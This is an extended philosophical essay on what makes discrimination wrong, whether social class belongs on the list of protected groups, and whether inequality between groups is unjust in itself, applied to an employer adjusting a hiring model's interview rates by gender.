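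The example of smoking shows why a statistical disadvantage isn't enough to make a group a central case. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagines an employer who reads that smokers work less hard on average and gives the job to a less qualified non-smoker. A hard-working smoker can fairly complain that the employer judged him by other people's behaviour. But few would consider his complaint as serious as that of a woman whom an employer rejects because women on average take more leave. As Binns notes, this suggests that the objection to discrimination is not to generalising as such. The smoker's case differs because society does not rank him below other people.

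Smoking can still be a proxy for something else, such as class. In Britain, manual workers smoke far more than professionals, so a rule against smokers will exclude more working-class applicants. An egalitarian could object to the rule for that reason without thinking that we should equalise outcomes between smokers and non-smokers.

People don't choose plain looks or low talent, but both are closer to smoking than to race. Looks affect people in many settings, but plain people rarely form a group with a recognised lower standing. Talent also affects whether someone can do the job, so fair equality of opportunity allows it to affect a person's prospects. Luck egalitarians may still want to help both groups, and taxation can help people with little talent without changing hiring.

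The best explanation for treating race and gender as central cases, then, is that both are salient in many areas of life and both are the basis of a lasting hierarchy. The same explanation makes social class a central case too, and in India it would also include caste.

### The Equality Act's list

The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Social class is not among them. *Some More Equal Than Others*, a critique of the Act from the think tank Prosperity, calls class and geography the factors that most reliably determine people's prospects in modern Britain. It proposes replacing the Act with a much smaller law, but the same observation could equally support adding class to the list.

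Some details of the Act fit the explanation from hierarchy and salience. An employer can justify treating someone worse because of age by showing that the treatment is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. An employer who openly discriminates by race cannot use this defence. The Act lets employers favour disabled people over non-disabled people, but not the reverse. It counts severe disfigurement as a disability but does not protect people who are merely plain-looking, and regulations under the Act exclude nicotine addiction from the definition of disability.

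Other details fit the hierarchy explanation less well. A man can sue for sex discrimination and a white person for race discrimination, although neither belongs to the subordinate group. Perhaps hierarchy explains why sex is on the list, and the rule applies to everyone because that makes it easier to administer and to defend politically. But marriage is on the list too, and it would be hard to argue that married people in Britain are now a subordinate class.

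The Act also covers only some areas of life. According to *Parental Duties of Non-Discrimination and the Scope of Anti-Discrimination Law*, these include work, education, housing, services to the public and associations, but not the family. Parents who spend more on a son's education than a daughter's do not breach the Act. Privacy and the difficulty of enforcement explain this exclusion better than a general egalitarian principle alone. Such a principle would seem to cover the family, since Okin was surely right that girls and boys acquire unequal expectations at home.

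Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the legal list. Moreau (2020), in *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality*, counts it in a theory's favour if the theory explains basic features of discrimination law as well as the complaints of actual victims. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, replies that a moral philosopher in the 1950s should not have tried to fit the law of the time, because that law reflected the wrong values. We would need a moral argument to show that the present law is a better guide. An employer who takes the groups for a fairness constraint straight from the Act therefore knows which groups may bring a claim, but does not yet know which are owed equal outcomes.

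### The case for adding class

Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen build their case for adding class on what most people already believe about race and sex:

1. The law should prohibit direct discrimination by race, caste and sex.
2. If so, it should also prohibit direct discrimination by socioeconomic class.
3. If the law should prohibit direct discrimination based on some trait, it should also prohibit indirect discrimination based on that trait.

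Direct discrimination uses a rule that is not neutral on its face, such as "no women". Indirect discrimination uses a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages one group and that no legitimate aim can justify.

To support the second premise, they take four accounts of why the law should prohibit race or sex discrimination and apply each to class. One concerns subordination, and stigma against the poor helps to keep them subordinate. On Deborah Hellman's account, an act demeans people if it conveys that they have a lower moral status and comes from someone with power over them. Interviewers at some Indian firms asked graduates of elite universities about their family background and looked unfavourably on those from poorer families, which seems to meet both conditions. Tarunabh Khaitan's account concerns groups that lack several of the goods needed for a free life, as poor people do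 almost by definition. Sophia Moreau's account concerns deliberative freedom, which means not having to treat certain traits as drawbacks when deciding how to live. A working-class student who wonders whether her accent will be well received at a university is treating her accent as a possible drawback.

An obvious objection to banning class discrimination is that shops would have to stop charging prices, since a poor person who can't afford something goes without it because she is poor. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen ask us to compare a homeless man who cannot pay with one who can but is turned away by the shopkeeper anyway. Only the second man is treated as an outcast, so a law could forbid turning him away and still let shops charge prices. Progressive taxes would also remain legal, because they classify people by income rather than class. Lawmakers could also define the protected trait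 as socioeconomic disadvantage, so that rich people would have no claim against these taxes.

I find this part of the argument convincing. The reasons for forbidding a firm to reject people because their parents were Dalits seem also to count against rejecting people because their parents were cleaners.

The third premise has much larger consequences. Some employers count unpaid internships as experience, and applicants from poor homes can seldom afford to work for nothing. Under a ban on indirect class discrimination, these employers would have to justify counting internships, and higher profits would not be a sufficient reason. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin points out that very few employment practices have no class-based effect, so firms would have to defend nearly all of them. The ban would also reach well beyond hiring. Indian schools that leave eggs out of free lunches harm the poorest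 children most, and inheritance laws favour the children of the rich, so judges could end up deciding questions of diet and tax that voters usually decide.

Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen consider three responses to the cost that banning indirect class discrimination would impose on employers, and don't think any of them is fully satisfactory. Employers could bear the cost. Legislators could leave indirect class discrimination lawful, or they could make every kind of indirect discrimination easier to justify, which would weaken the protection that women and racial minorities now have. Leaving it lawful because of the cost has an especially odd result. The cost is high because class strongly influences who acquires skills. If class had less influence, a ban would cost employers less, so the case for protecting the poor would be stronger when they needed protection less.

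Their argument also has implications for race. In many countries, members of some racial groups are more likely to be poor, so policies that harm the poor disproportionately harm those groups. Existing law on indirect race discrimination could therefore reach many of the same policies, and the objection about judges applies to that law too.

So cost can give the employer with the hiring model a reason to do less about class, or to act more slowly, but it does not show that working-class applicants have a weaker claim than women. If the model gives points for unpaid internships, dropping those points would be a cheap first step. The Equality Act's omission of class is not a good enough reason for an employer to check interview rates by gender but refuse even to look at class background.

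### Whether discrimination is wrong because it creates inequality

The word "subset" raises a different difficulty. Almost everyone agrees that employers should not discriminate by race or gender. But an employer can cite this agreement in support of a group constraint that equalises outcomes only if discrimination is wrong because it makes people unequal.

Segall argues that whenever discrimination is bad in itself, it is bad because it makes people's opportunities unequal. He reaches this view partly by rejecting accounts that appeal to intent, efficiency, false representation, prejudice, respect or desert.

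Each of these seems open to a fairly simple objection. Intent can't be essential if a promotion rule may shut women out without anyone wanting it to. Discrimination often wastes talent, but a shop with racist customers may earn more by hiring only white staff, and that doesn't make its policy any better. The legal scholar Larry Alexander held that discriminators act on mistaken moral judgments about other people's worth. But an employer may think women as worthy as men and still avoid hiring them because, on average, they take more parental leave. And if discrimination had to convey contempt, a manager who secretly threw away women's applications would be doing nothing wrong as long as nobody found out.

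Desert is a more serious rival, since we often say that the victim deserved the job. Segall replies with a case of headhunting, in which an employer skips open competition and directly recruits the person who would have deserved to win. This hire is not objectionable on grounds of desert, but Segall thinks something bad has still happened. The natural explanation is that the others never had a chance to compete.

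Segall's account is narrower than one that appeals to harm. A progressive tax may harm the very rich, but it does not put them at a disadvantage relative to others. Segall's account also covers individuals, whereas Fiss's concerns harm to a group's status. On Segall's view, a person who has less opportunity than another has a complaint even if her group's average is no lower.

Arguing by elimination works only if discrimination is bad for a single reason. If there are several reasons, each rejected account may be right about some cases, and a counterexample shows only that the account is not right about all of them.

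Segregation is the hardest case for Segall. Suppose a headmaster orders black pupils to sit on one side of the hall and white pupils on the other. The seats are equally good, so nobody loses an opportunity. Segall agrees that the order would be wrong unless it were part of some educational exercise. He adds that an order would be more offensive than a request, and more offensive from the headmaster than from a teacher. If the headmaster had divided the pupils by eye colour instead, we would think him eccentric.

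Separating pupils by eye colour and separating them by race both leave opportunities equal, so inequality of opportunity can't explain why only separating them by race is offensive. Someone who holds Segall's view could answer that segregation never leaves opportunities equal in practice, because it marks black pupils as inferior and keeps them away from useful contacts. That answer is good for whole school systems but much weaker for a single morning in the school hall. The other possible answer is that the headmaster commits a different wrong, which we call discrimination only loosely. I think that concedes too much, since a theory of discrimination ought to cover racial segregation.

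### Holmes, and accounts that appeal to attitudes

Elisa Holmes goes much further in *Anti-Discrimination Rights Without Equality* (2005). In a passage Binns quotes, she writes that the connection between anti-discrimination laws and equality is "at best negligible" and too weak to justify those laws. Segall takes her to share the philosopher Matt Cavanagh's view that the problem is people succeeding or failing because of other people's prejudice.

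A case from Mississippi helps show why someone might agree with her. The city of Jackson closed its public swimming pools rather than let black and white residents swim together, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed this because the pools were closed to everyone. Neither group had any access to the pools, so their shares were equal. Most people would now say that the city still discriminated. If so, the wrong seems to lie in its reason for closing the pools rather than in anyone's unequal share.

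Simons (2016), in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*, defends the link between discrimination and equality. A white applicant who complains that a university considered race is objecting that it rejected him but admitted a minority applicant with the same qualifications. Without that disadvantage, Simons says, he would have no complaint. Simons tests the point with an imaginary tax office that makes black people file two weeks early one year and white people the next, so that nobody loses overall. This still seems troubling, but Simons thinks that is largely because of America's long history of racial inequality. He also finds it plausible that closing the pools was a comparative injustice, even though the city denied them to everyone.

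I think Simons is right that discrimination is comparative. The Equality Act's test is whether an employer treats someone less favourably than he treats, or would treat, other people. But this helps the employer with the hiring model less than it may appear to. A woman's right not to be treated worse than a man would have been is comparative, yet a firm can fully respect it while interviewing half the men and a quarter of the women.

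Other accounts concern the discriminator's state of mind. Binns lists Thomas Scanlon, Arneson and Annabelle Lever among philosophers who think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's animosity towards certain salient groups or preference for others. In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for people as persons, which can mean disregard for either their equality or their autonomy. Equality in this account means equal worth, which an employer can respect while still turning an applicant down.

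On these accounts, a predictive model can't discriminate by itself, because it holds nobody in contempt. Its developers might discriminate if they deliberately build in a bias or ignore one they should have noticed, and so might the managers whose past decisions the model learned from. A gap that arises without any such failing may be unfair, but it would not be wrongful discrimination. Eidelson still accepts that laws against indirect discrimination are often justified, so his view allows some of these gaps to be corrected.

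### Moreau's three wrongs

Moreau thinks discrimination can be wrong for three different reasons. It may subordinate people, deny them deliberative freedom, or leave them without a basic good, which is something a person needs to be an equal in her society and to be seen as one. Each of these is enough to make discrimination wrongful, and many real cases involve more than one. The headmaster marks black pupils as inferior even though their seats are as good as anyone's. A government that leaves indigenous reserves without safe drinking water denies the residents a basic good, whatever its officials think of them.

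She thinks all three are ways of failing to treat someone as an equal. *A Question of Inequality*, the opening chapter of her book, explains that treating people as equals does not mean giving everyone the same amount. If she gives two pies to one colleague, none to another, and one to everyone else, she has treated the first two unequally, but only the one without a pie has any reason to complain. As she understands them, discrimination laws require that nobody be treated as having a lower status than others.

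Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that three wrongs are enough. People who complain of discrimination almost always object, at least in part, that it left them worse off, and he asks why plain harm should not count as well. He also questions the step from a bad social pattern to an individual act. Many acts together may keep women subordinate, but showing that each act is wrong takes a further argument, just as it would to show that a single flight is wrong because flights together contribute to global warming. This matters for a firm whose hiring model is one of thousands, because the firm may have very little effect on women's position in society.

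If Moreau is right, "subset" is true in one sense, because wrongful discrimination by race or gender belongs to a larger class of failures to treat people as equals. Moreau gives examples that are not discrimination, such as forcing twenty people picked at random to their knees. But this equality is equality of standing. To justify equal interview rates on this basis, the employer has to show that the gap in interviews lowers women's standing, limits their freedom in a way they have a right to object to, or keeps a basic good from them.

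### What follows if discrimination is not about unequal outcomes

Using its original model, the employer interviewed everyone with a high score, which meant twice as many men as women. If Holmes, Scanlon or Eidelson is right, and nobody involved was prejudiced, careless or disrespectful, then the employer probably did not wrong the women by discriminating. The gap may still be unfair. If girls in that country have worse schools, for example, their unequal prospects violate fair equality of opportunity, and a luck egalitarian would also condemn the inequality. But the employer must then make that argument in full, with evidence about schools, and cannot simply rely on the general agreement that sex discrimination is wrong.

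The ban might even count against the correction. When the employer replaces 25 high-scoring men with 25 low-scoring women, those men lose their interviews partly because they are men. A defender of the correction can reply that it expresses no contempt for men and does not lower their standing. That is a good reply to Eidelson or Moreau, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that people have an individual right to have their sex ignored. Foran's *Discrimination as an Individual Wrong* (2019; abstract on PhilPeople) argues that anti-discrimination rights protect individuals from wrongful treatment and do not directly advance the interests of groups. On that view, nobody can derive a group constraint from those rights.

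Segall's view helps the employer more, because it treats discrimination as a matter of unequal opportunity. But it supports equal chances for individuals, which, as with Rawls's principle, need not produce equal interview rates.

In his 2018 paper, Binns sets aside the dispute between Holmes and Segall because he is asking when an algorithmic system is unfair, whether or not the unfairness also counts as discrimination. This is reasonable up to a point. If girls' schools are worse, for example, a luck egalitarian can object to the resulting gap in interviews without a theory of discrimination.

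But he can't set it aside when choosing the groups. Researchers on fair machine learning usually take their groups from discrimination law, and Binns warns against using a fixed legal list without asking why those classes are on it. Why they are there depends partly on what is wrong with discrimination. If the law exists to stop employers from acting on contempt, its list will contain the traits that people tend to despise, which need not be the ones that most reduce a person's opportunities. An employer who wants to equalise opportunities would then have reason to start from evidence about who lacks them, and in many countries that evidence would point to class as readily as to gender.

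## Deciding whether inequality between groups is unjust in itself

Suppose a society has four members, two in group X and two in group Y. Each of them has either 10 units or 2 units of whatever good matters to justice. Here are two ways the units could fall:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Split society | 10 and 10 | 2 and 2 |
| Mixed society | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |

Two societies can have the same inequality among individuals but different inequality between groups. For example, each might have two people with 10 units of some good and two people with 2. In the split society, both people with 10 are in group X and both people with 2 are in group Y, so the groups average 10 and 2. In the mixed society, each group has one person with 10 and one with 2, so both groups average 6. If inequality between groups is unjust in itself, the mixed society is more just. An employer who equalises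 interview rates between men and women would then make things more just in one respect, even if inequality among individual applicants stayed the same.

Economists divide total inequality into between-group inequality, which comes from differences in group averages, and within-group inequality, which comes from differences among members of the same group. Write $x_i$ for a person's share, $\bar{x}$ for the overall average and $\bar{x}_{g(i)}$ for the average of that person's group. With variance as the measure,

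$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_i (\bar{x}_{g(i)}-\bar{x})^2 + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x}_{g(i)})^2$$

The total, on the left, is 16 in both societies, but all of it is between groups in the split society and within groups in the mixed one.

This division depends on which groups we pick. If we sort the members of the mixed society into those with 10 and those with 2, all the inequality is between groups again, and we could sort any unequal society this way. So nobody can sensibly think that inequality between groups is unjust no matter how we draw the groups. Anyone who thinks it is unjust in itself has to explain why X and Y are the groups to compare.

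### What makes the split society look worse

Many people will prefer the mixed society. Some will picture X as white and Y as black, and suspect that racism produced the split. They may well be right, but then they are objecting to how the shares came about. It is harder to say what is wrong with the split society if we know nothing about its cause.

Perhaps the members of group Y never had a chance. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, discusses this contrast on a larger scale by comparing two societies in which a few people are very well off and the rest are much worse off. In one, the well-off are a hereditary aristocracy, while in the other everybody has an equal chance at birth of being well off. Welfare is distributed in the same way in both, but Temkin expects many people to agree that the society with equal chances is better, largely or wholly because it has more equality of opportunity.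 He doesn't think equal chances make it fully just, since most of its members are still worse off through no choice of their own.

The mixed society is better for the same reason if each of its four members had an even chance of getting 10, but we can't tell from the shares alone whether they did. Perhaps the two people with 10 had rich parents and the two with 2 had poor ones. Then the people with 2 would have had no more chance of getting 10 than the members of Y had in the split society, and the mixed society would itself be split between rich and poor families.

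Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, isolates inequality between groups by imagining that people whose surnames begin with A to M are, by pure coincidence, richer than people whose surnames begin with N to Z. The inequality is severe, and the poor live in misery within sight of the rich. Most of us would object on behalf of poor people, but nobody would campaign for justice for people with N to Z surnames as a group. If someone redistributed the wealth so that both groups had the same average, but as many people were poor as before, it is hard to believe that the society would become any more just.

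The surname case counts heavily against the view that unequal averages are unjust in themselves. A defender can restrict the view to groups such as races and genders, but must then explain how these differ from groups sorted alphabetically by surname. A plausible answer will mention how membership affects people, for instance by limiting their chances or lowering their standing. The injustice then seems to lie in those effects.

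### Social position as a constraint

In *Equality of Whom?* (2001), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young made the best-known case for comparing groups. She argued that if we know only that one person has less than another, we can't tell whether the inequality is unjust, because we don't know how it arose. By comparing social groups we can find structural inequality, in which rules, other people's habits and the results of past decisions reinforce one another and leave people in some positions with far fewer options than people in others. She borrowed the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage. The bird could fly around any single wire, so we understand why it is trapped only when we see how the wires fit together.

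Lyon retells a later example of Young's about Sandy, a single mother who is persistently at risk of losing her home. Everyone involved, including Sandy, obeys the law and is well-intentioned and reasonable. She is at risk because of how housing, work and other ordinary arrangements combine, and many people in her position are at risk for the same reasons. If we compared Sandy with only one luckier person, we might attribute the difference to bad luck.

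In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young writes that no group exists apart from the individuals who compose it, and she does not think of groups as beings with interests of their own. But she distinguishes a social group, whose members stand in definite relations to one another and to outsiders, from an aggregate, whose members need not. The smokers in an insurer's tables are an aggregate, as are people with surnames from N to Z.

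Young's argument gives a strong reason to compare groups, but it does not make unequal averages unjust in themselves. *Equality*, an essay in *Political Concepts* that extends her account, argues that inequality is structural when certain social relations produce it. Suppose one member of Y in the split society wins a lottery, so that the shares in Y become 18 and 2 and both groups average 10. The other member of Y still faces every obstacle she faced before, so the structural inequality remains even though the averages are now equal.

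### Health and the chances of group members

Public health researchers usually compare groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008, revised 2021), the richest 1% of American men live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the gap among women is 10.1 years. In 2003 the public health researchers Paula Braveman and Sofia Gruskin defined health equity as the absence of systematic health differences between groups with different degrees of social advantage. The philosopher Norman Daniels holds that a health inequality is unjust if it results from an unjust distribution of the social factors that affect health, such as income and education.

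Eyal (2018), in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, examines Braveman, Daniels and Young's case for comparing groups. They argue that some differences between individuals, such as lifespan, are natural and inevitable, but that differences between social groups stem from problems such as discrimination, oppression and unfair prospects, and that governments can act on them.

This contrast is overstated, because governments can often also act on differences between individuals. Babies with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria used to suffer severe brain damage, but most now avoid it because hospitals test newborns and prescribe a special diet. A luck egalitarian would think it unjust to leave these babies untreated even if the disorder were equally common in every class and race.

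The appeal to prospects is stronger. It runs:

1. Members of group Y have worse health on average than members of group X, because of their social position.
2. So each member of Y has had worse chances of good health than a similar member of X.
3. It is unfair to have worse chances because of one's social position.
4. So each member of Y has suffered an injustice, including those who turned out healthy.

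Conclusion 4 would explain how comparing groups can reveal an injustice that doesn't show up in a list of individual outcomes. A member of Y who lives to 80 seems to have no complaint if we look only at her age at death, but she may have run an unfair risk of dying at 60.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, however. Suppose that 80% of X and 50% of Y live to age 80, and that everyone else dies at 60. If all the members of Y breathe the same polluted air, each of them may have had a 50% chance of reaching 80. But perhaps half of them work in a factory that cuts their chance to 20%, while the other half have the same 80% chance as members of X. The average chance in Y is 50% in both cases, but in the factory case only half of Y had unfair chances.

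Step 2 depends on how far a group's disadvantage extends to its luckier members. Racial disadvantage in the United States seems to extend a long way. Lyon gives the example of a black Wall Street banker who can't hail a cab on Fifth Avenue, and whose son attends an elite school but still faces groundless police searches. He also cites evidence from the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues that high-income African American families are far more likely than other high-income families to fall to lower incomes over generations.

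Even if all four steps hold, the complaint belongs to each member of Y, who has had worse chances than she should have had. Eyal concludes that inequality between groups is not bad in itself and can be bad only because of its effects or particular circumstances. For example, a racial gap in health may cause distrust, or it may exist because doctors ignore black patients' pain. He still thinks group inequalities are useful to measure.

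### Temkin's case for comparing individuals

Temkin thinks egalitarians should be concerned with individuals rather than groups. Most people who hear that he works on inequality immediately ask which groups he means, such as blacks and whites, women and men, or Americans and Ethiopians. In any unequal situation, we can say how much each individual has to complain about, from nothing for the best-off to the most for the worst-off. He argues that our judgement of the whole situation generally rests on how the individuals fare.

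Suppose we measure a person's complaint by adding up how far she falls below each person who has more. Each person with 2 falls 8 below two people with 10, so her complaint is 16 whether the society is split or mixed. On this measure, neither society is worse.

Temkin supports his view with examples of transfers between and within races. White people may be much better off than black people on average, but some white people are much worse off than some black people. Egalitarians should therefore favour a transfer from a better-off white person to a worse-off black person, and oppose one from a worse-off white person to a better-off black person unless it had indirect long-term benefits. Both transfers would narrow the gap in averages by the same amount. Egalitarians should also favour transfers from better-off to worse-off black people, even though these would not change the averages.

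Lippert-Rasmussen (2007), in *My Choice, Our Choice*, puts a similar objection in terms of men and women. To give it some numbers, suppose these are the shares of three men and three women:

| | Men | Men's average | Women | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 10, 10, 2 | 7.33 | 14, 3, 3 | 6.67 |
| After the transfer | 10, 10, 1 | 7 | 15, 3, 3 | 7 |

The transfer takes 1 unit from the poorest of the six people and gives it to the richest. If equality between men and women matters in itself, this is good in one respect.

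A defender of group equality could accept that and still say the transfer is bad overall. Temkin can't easily object, because he defends equality between individuals in much the same way. When critics point out that someone who valued only equality wouldn't care whether everybody was equally rich or equally poor, he answers that equality is one value among several. So the transfers refute the view that only group averages matter, but not the view that they matter a little. The surnames are a bigger problem for this modest view, since equalizing the averages between people with surnames in the first and second halves of the alphabet doesn't seem to improve anything.

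### Disadvantage in one good and disadvantage overall

Courts deal with group disadvantage mainly in cases of indirect discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case, a company required a high-school education and satisfactory aptitude test scores for hiring or transfer. The work required neither, and the requirements excluded black applicants at a much higher rate because those applicants had long attended segregated schools.

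In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* (2014), Lippert-Rasmussen denies that a rule is unjust simply because it puts a group at a disproportionate disadvantage. He leaves open whether many such rules are nevertheless unjust.

Lippert-Rasmussen imagines humanities faculties that select students with a language test on which immigrants do worse. The immigrants who fail apply to schools of law, medicine and engineering instead, where they become overrepresented, and as a result their lives go better than other people's. The test disadvantages immigrants in one good, humanities places, but leaves them better off overall. He says the test may be wrong for other reasons, but its effect on the overall distribution is not unjust to immigrants. Yet people who complain of indirect discrimination nearly always point to a shortfall in one good, such as women's share of chief executive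 posts. If they looked at overall shares instead, they would mean something quite different by indirect discrimination from what lawyers and the public now mean.

The argument assumes that a gain in one good can make up for a loss in another. Michael Walzer denied this in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that each kind of good should be distributed by its own principle, such as medical care by need and university places by merit. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that even on Walzer's view, not every gap between groups is unjust. Women might have worse results than men for one disease even if health care as a whole went to those who needed it, and selection by merit may give one group fewer university places.

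Rawls gives a stronger reason to object when the compensation is money. He ranked fair equality of opportunity above the principle that governs income, so a society could not exclude women from senior posts and compensate them with generous allowances. But this ranking doesn't help the immigrants much, because their compensation is access to other desirable positions.

The distinction matters less often in practice if disadvantages cluster. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit have argued that people who lose out on one good usually lose out on others too. If they are right, cases like the immigrants' will be rare. The employer with the hiring model can reasonably take this into account, since women who get fewer interviews at one firm may well get fewer elsewhere, and a job affects income, security and standing. But the employer would then be relying on facts about women's lives as a whole,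 which the firm's own interview rates do not measure.

### What group averages leave out

Lippert-Rasmussen also objects that comparing groups overlooks differences among the people within them. A firm that selects managers by how assertive they are may hire more men than women. But the most assertive women benefit from the test, and the least assertive men do badly. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore asks why we should say that the test disadvantages women, when we could say that it disadvantages unassertive people of both sexes.

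The difficulty becomes more serious when a rule harms a few members of a group so much that it lowers the group's average while helping most of its members. He compares the benefits that people would receive under two rules:

| | Top 5% of men | Other men | Men's average | Top 5% of women | Other women | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 490 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 | 111 |
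| Rule II | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

On average, men are 1 behind women under rule I and 20 behind under rule II. Yet rule II makes 95% of men better off, and the only men who lose are the ones who had by far the most. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks rule II involves less objectionable inequality, although averages alone would suggest that it disadvantages men.

One of his reasons for rule II, that it reduces the inequality between most men and most women, is weaker than it looks. The absolute gap between them is 20 under both rules, and only the ratio changes, with most men rising from 82% to 83% of what most women have. The case for rule II therefore rests mainly on the huge inequality it removes among men and on the gains to people who had less.

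A defender of group comparison could compare medians instead of averages. The median man is 20 behind the median woman under both rules, so the change no longer looks like a setback for men. But the medians would also stay the same if a rule ruined the poorest tenth of one group. Any single figure for a group leaves out some of what happens to its members. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that even in *Griggs*, black workers who had finished high school gained in one respect from the company's rule, because it spared them competition from black workers who had not.

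He infers that underrepresentation alone does not show that a group has suffered injustice. (He also argues that group equality can leave everybody worse off, as equality between individuals can.) If Ivy League universities admit Asian Americans in numbers above their share of the population, everyone else is disadvantaged in one sense, but we would not usually call this unjust indirect discrimination. We are much more willing to call it that when African Americans are underrepresented, and Lippert-Rasmussen asks what the relevant difference is. Young's account suggests an answer. Low African American numbers result from segregated schooling and many other constraints that have reinforced one another, and nothing similar explains the numbers for non-Asian applicants as a whole.

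### When the choices of a group and its members come apart

Luck egalitarians excuse an inequality when the people who have less are responsible for it. In *My Choice, Our Choice*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that this condition is ambiguous, because a group can be responsible for a disadvantage that no member is individually responsible for.

Adam and Betty grow crops, and each can either help the other or work alone. Their shares depend on what both of them do, with Adam's given first:

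| | Betty helps | Betty works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adam helps | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| Adam works alone | 110, 90 | 95, 95 |

Charles has 100 whatever happens. Suppose Adam and Betty both work alone and get 95 each. Adam is worse off than Charles, but not through his own choice, since he would have had only 90 if he had helped Betty while she still worked alone. The same is true of Betty. But if both had helped, they would have had 100 each, so as a group they are worse off through their own choices.

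The reverse can happen too. Doris has 100, and Eric and Fred have 90 each. A treasure worth 10 washes ashore, and either man could take it with little effort, but only one can have it. Neither bothers. Each is worse off than Doris through his own laziness. But if one had taken it, the two would still have averaged only 95, so as a group they would have been worse off than Doris whatever they did.

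One response is to judge inequality between individuals separately from inequality between groups. Either kind would be bad whenever the worse-off individuals or group had not chosen it. On this view, it is bad that Adam and Betty are each worse off than Charles, but not that they are worse off as a group. It is bad that Eric and Fred are worse off as a group, but not that each is worse off as an individual.

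Lippert-Rasmussen rejects this view because it gives us a reason to compensate Eric and Fred, who were merely lazy, on the ground that their group could not have caught up. It also gives us a reason to compensate Adam and Betty, who could easily have reached 100 together. If we had 5 units to give away, he thinks it would be better to give them to two other people who also had 95 but could have done nothing about it. He proposes instead that it is bad for individuals to be worse off only if neither their own choices nor the choices of their group explain it. Collective choice matters on this proposal, but the bad thing is always an individual being worse off.

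He then considers exceptions for people who tried to cooperate, people who held back out of solidarity, and cases in which cooperation would have been unreasonably difficult or burdensome. The last exception is essential if we apply the proposal to gender. Suppose any woman who asks for a rise on her own will lose her manager's goodwill, but all the women in the industry would get a rise if they asked together. Without the exception, we would have to say that the women collectively chose their low pay, so it is not unjust. But it is very hard for thousands of strangers to act together, so the exception will nearly always apply to groups as large as women or a racial minority.

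Eric and Fred's situation also resembles a more troubling one, in which a firm will promote only one black employee. Two are qualified, and either could have the post if the other did not apply. If both are too lazy to apply, Lippert-Rasmussen's proposal implies that their earning less than a white manager is not bad. But the firm has still treated them unjustly. We can explain this without saying that their group has a complaint of its own. Each black employee can be promoted only if the other is not, while a white employee can be promoted whatever his white colleagues do. Each black employee therefore has worse access to promotion than a white colleague, and luck egalitarians such as Cohen already object to that.

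In a footnote, Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that one could care about group inequality only as a tie-breaker. The four-person comparison is such a tie, so his argument doesn't rule out a slight preference for the mixed society. But someone with that preference would also have to use inequality between people with different surnames as a tie-breaker, or explain why not.

### Two claims about individuals

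People on both sides of this dispute tend to confuse two claims. The first, which philosophers often call normative individualism, is that only individuals ultimately matter, so an inequality can be bad only because of how it affects people's lives. The second is that we may assess justice only by comparing individuals with one another.

Lyon accepts normative individualism but rejects the restriction on how we may assess justice. He imagines labour regulators who visit a company, conclude that workers have too little say over their conditions, and propose a law to give workers more power. Before the law comes into force, two of the company's three owners lose their money and take factory jobs in a nearby city. Many years later the third owner's daughter, born after the visit, starts work there too. The law helps all three. If the regulators had been concerned only with the particular people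 working on the day of their visit, it would be an accident, or even a mistake, that the law helped these three. Lyon thinks it is more accurate to say that the regulators were concerned with workers as a group.

An individualist can reply that they were concerned with whichever individuals would turn out to be workers. Lyon answers that this is concern for the group under a different description. If he is right, the disagreement is mostly about words, and his example doesn't show that inequality between workers and owners is unjust apart from its effects on the people in those positions. But it does show that what present individuals have can be the wrong thing to examine. Two policies might give today's members of group Y the same amount, while only one of them repeals a law that would hold back people born into Y later.

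Temkin remarks that individuals, and not groups, are the proper objects of moral concern. If so, we should not treat a race or a gender as a victim over and above its members. But comparing the members' shares one by one may still miss some of what is unjust to them, and Temkin himself accepts that we may need to focus on groups when we respond to discrimination.

### What each egalitarian principle supports

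Luck egalitarians have the most reason to accept both claims, since they compare individuals rather than groups. If nobody's choices explain the shares, a luck egalitarian who cares only about outcomes will find the split and mixed societies equally unjust. One who cares about access, as Cohen does, will prefer whichever society gave the people with 2 a better opportunity to get 10. For both, race and gender matter as causes of disadvantage.

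Fair equality of opportunity also concerns what each individual can claim, but applying it requires sorting people into groups. One woman's career doesn't show what her prospects were, since she may have been lucky or unlucky. We have to compare how people with the same talent and willingness fare when they start from different positions. If all four people in the example are equally able and willing, and membership of Y kept two of them at 2, the split society violates the principle. The mixed society violates it too if parents' wealth decided who got 10. If the people with 10 are more talented, both societies may satisfy it.

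Relational egalitarians have the most reason to think that assessing justice can involve more than comparing individuals. A racial hierarchy ranks people by race, and a list of what each person has would not describe it. But they do not object to a gap between groups as such. In *Health Inequalities and Relational Egalitarianism*, Kelleher (2015) distinguishes three relational views and finds that none of them rests on the mere fact that one person or group is healthier than another.

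On one of the three views, which Kelleher draws partly from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, what people are owed depends on who caused the harm. In one example, a driver negligently injures a girl, who will die unless he gives her all the blood he can safely spare. The same blood could instead save two other children. Pogge thinks the driver must give it to the girl, because he is responsible for her condition. By the same reasoning, a state that made a minority ill by housing it beside a chemical works owes its members more than it would owe people who had the same illness by chance.

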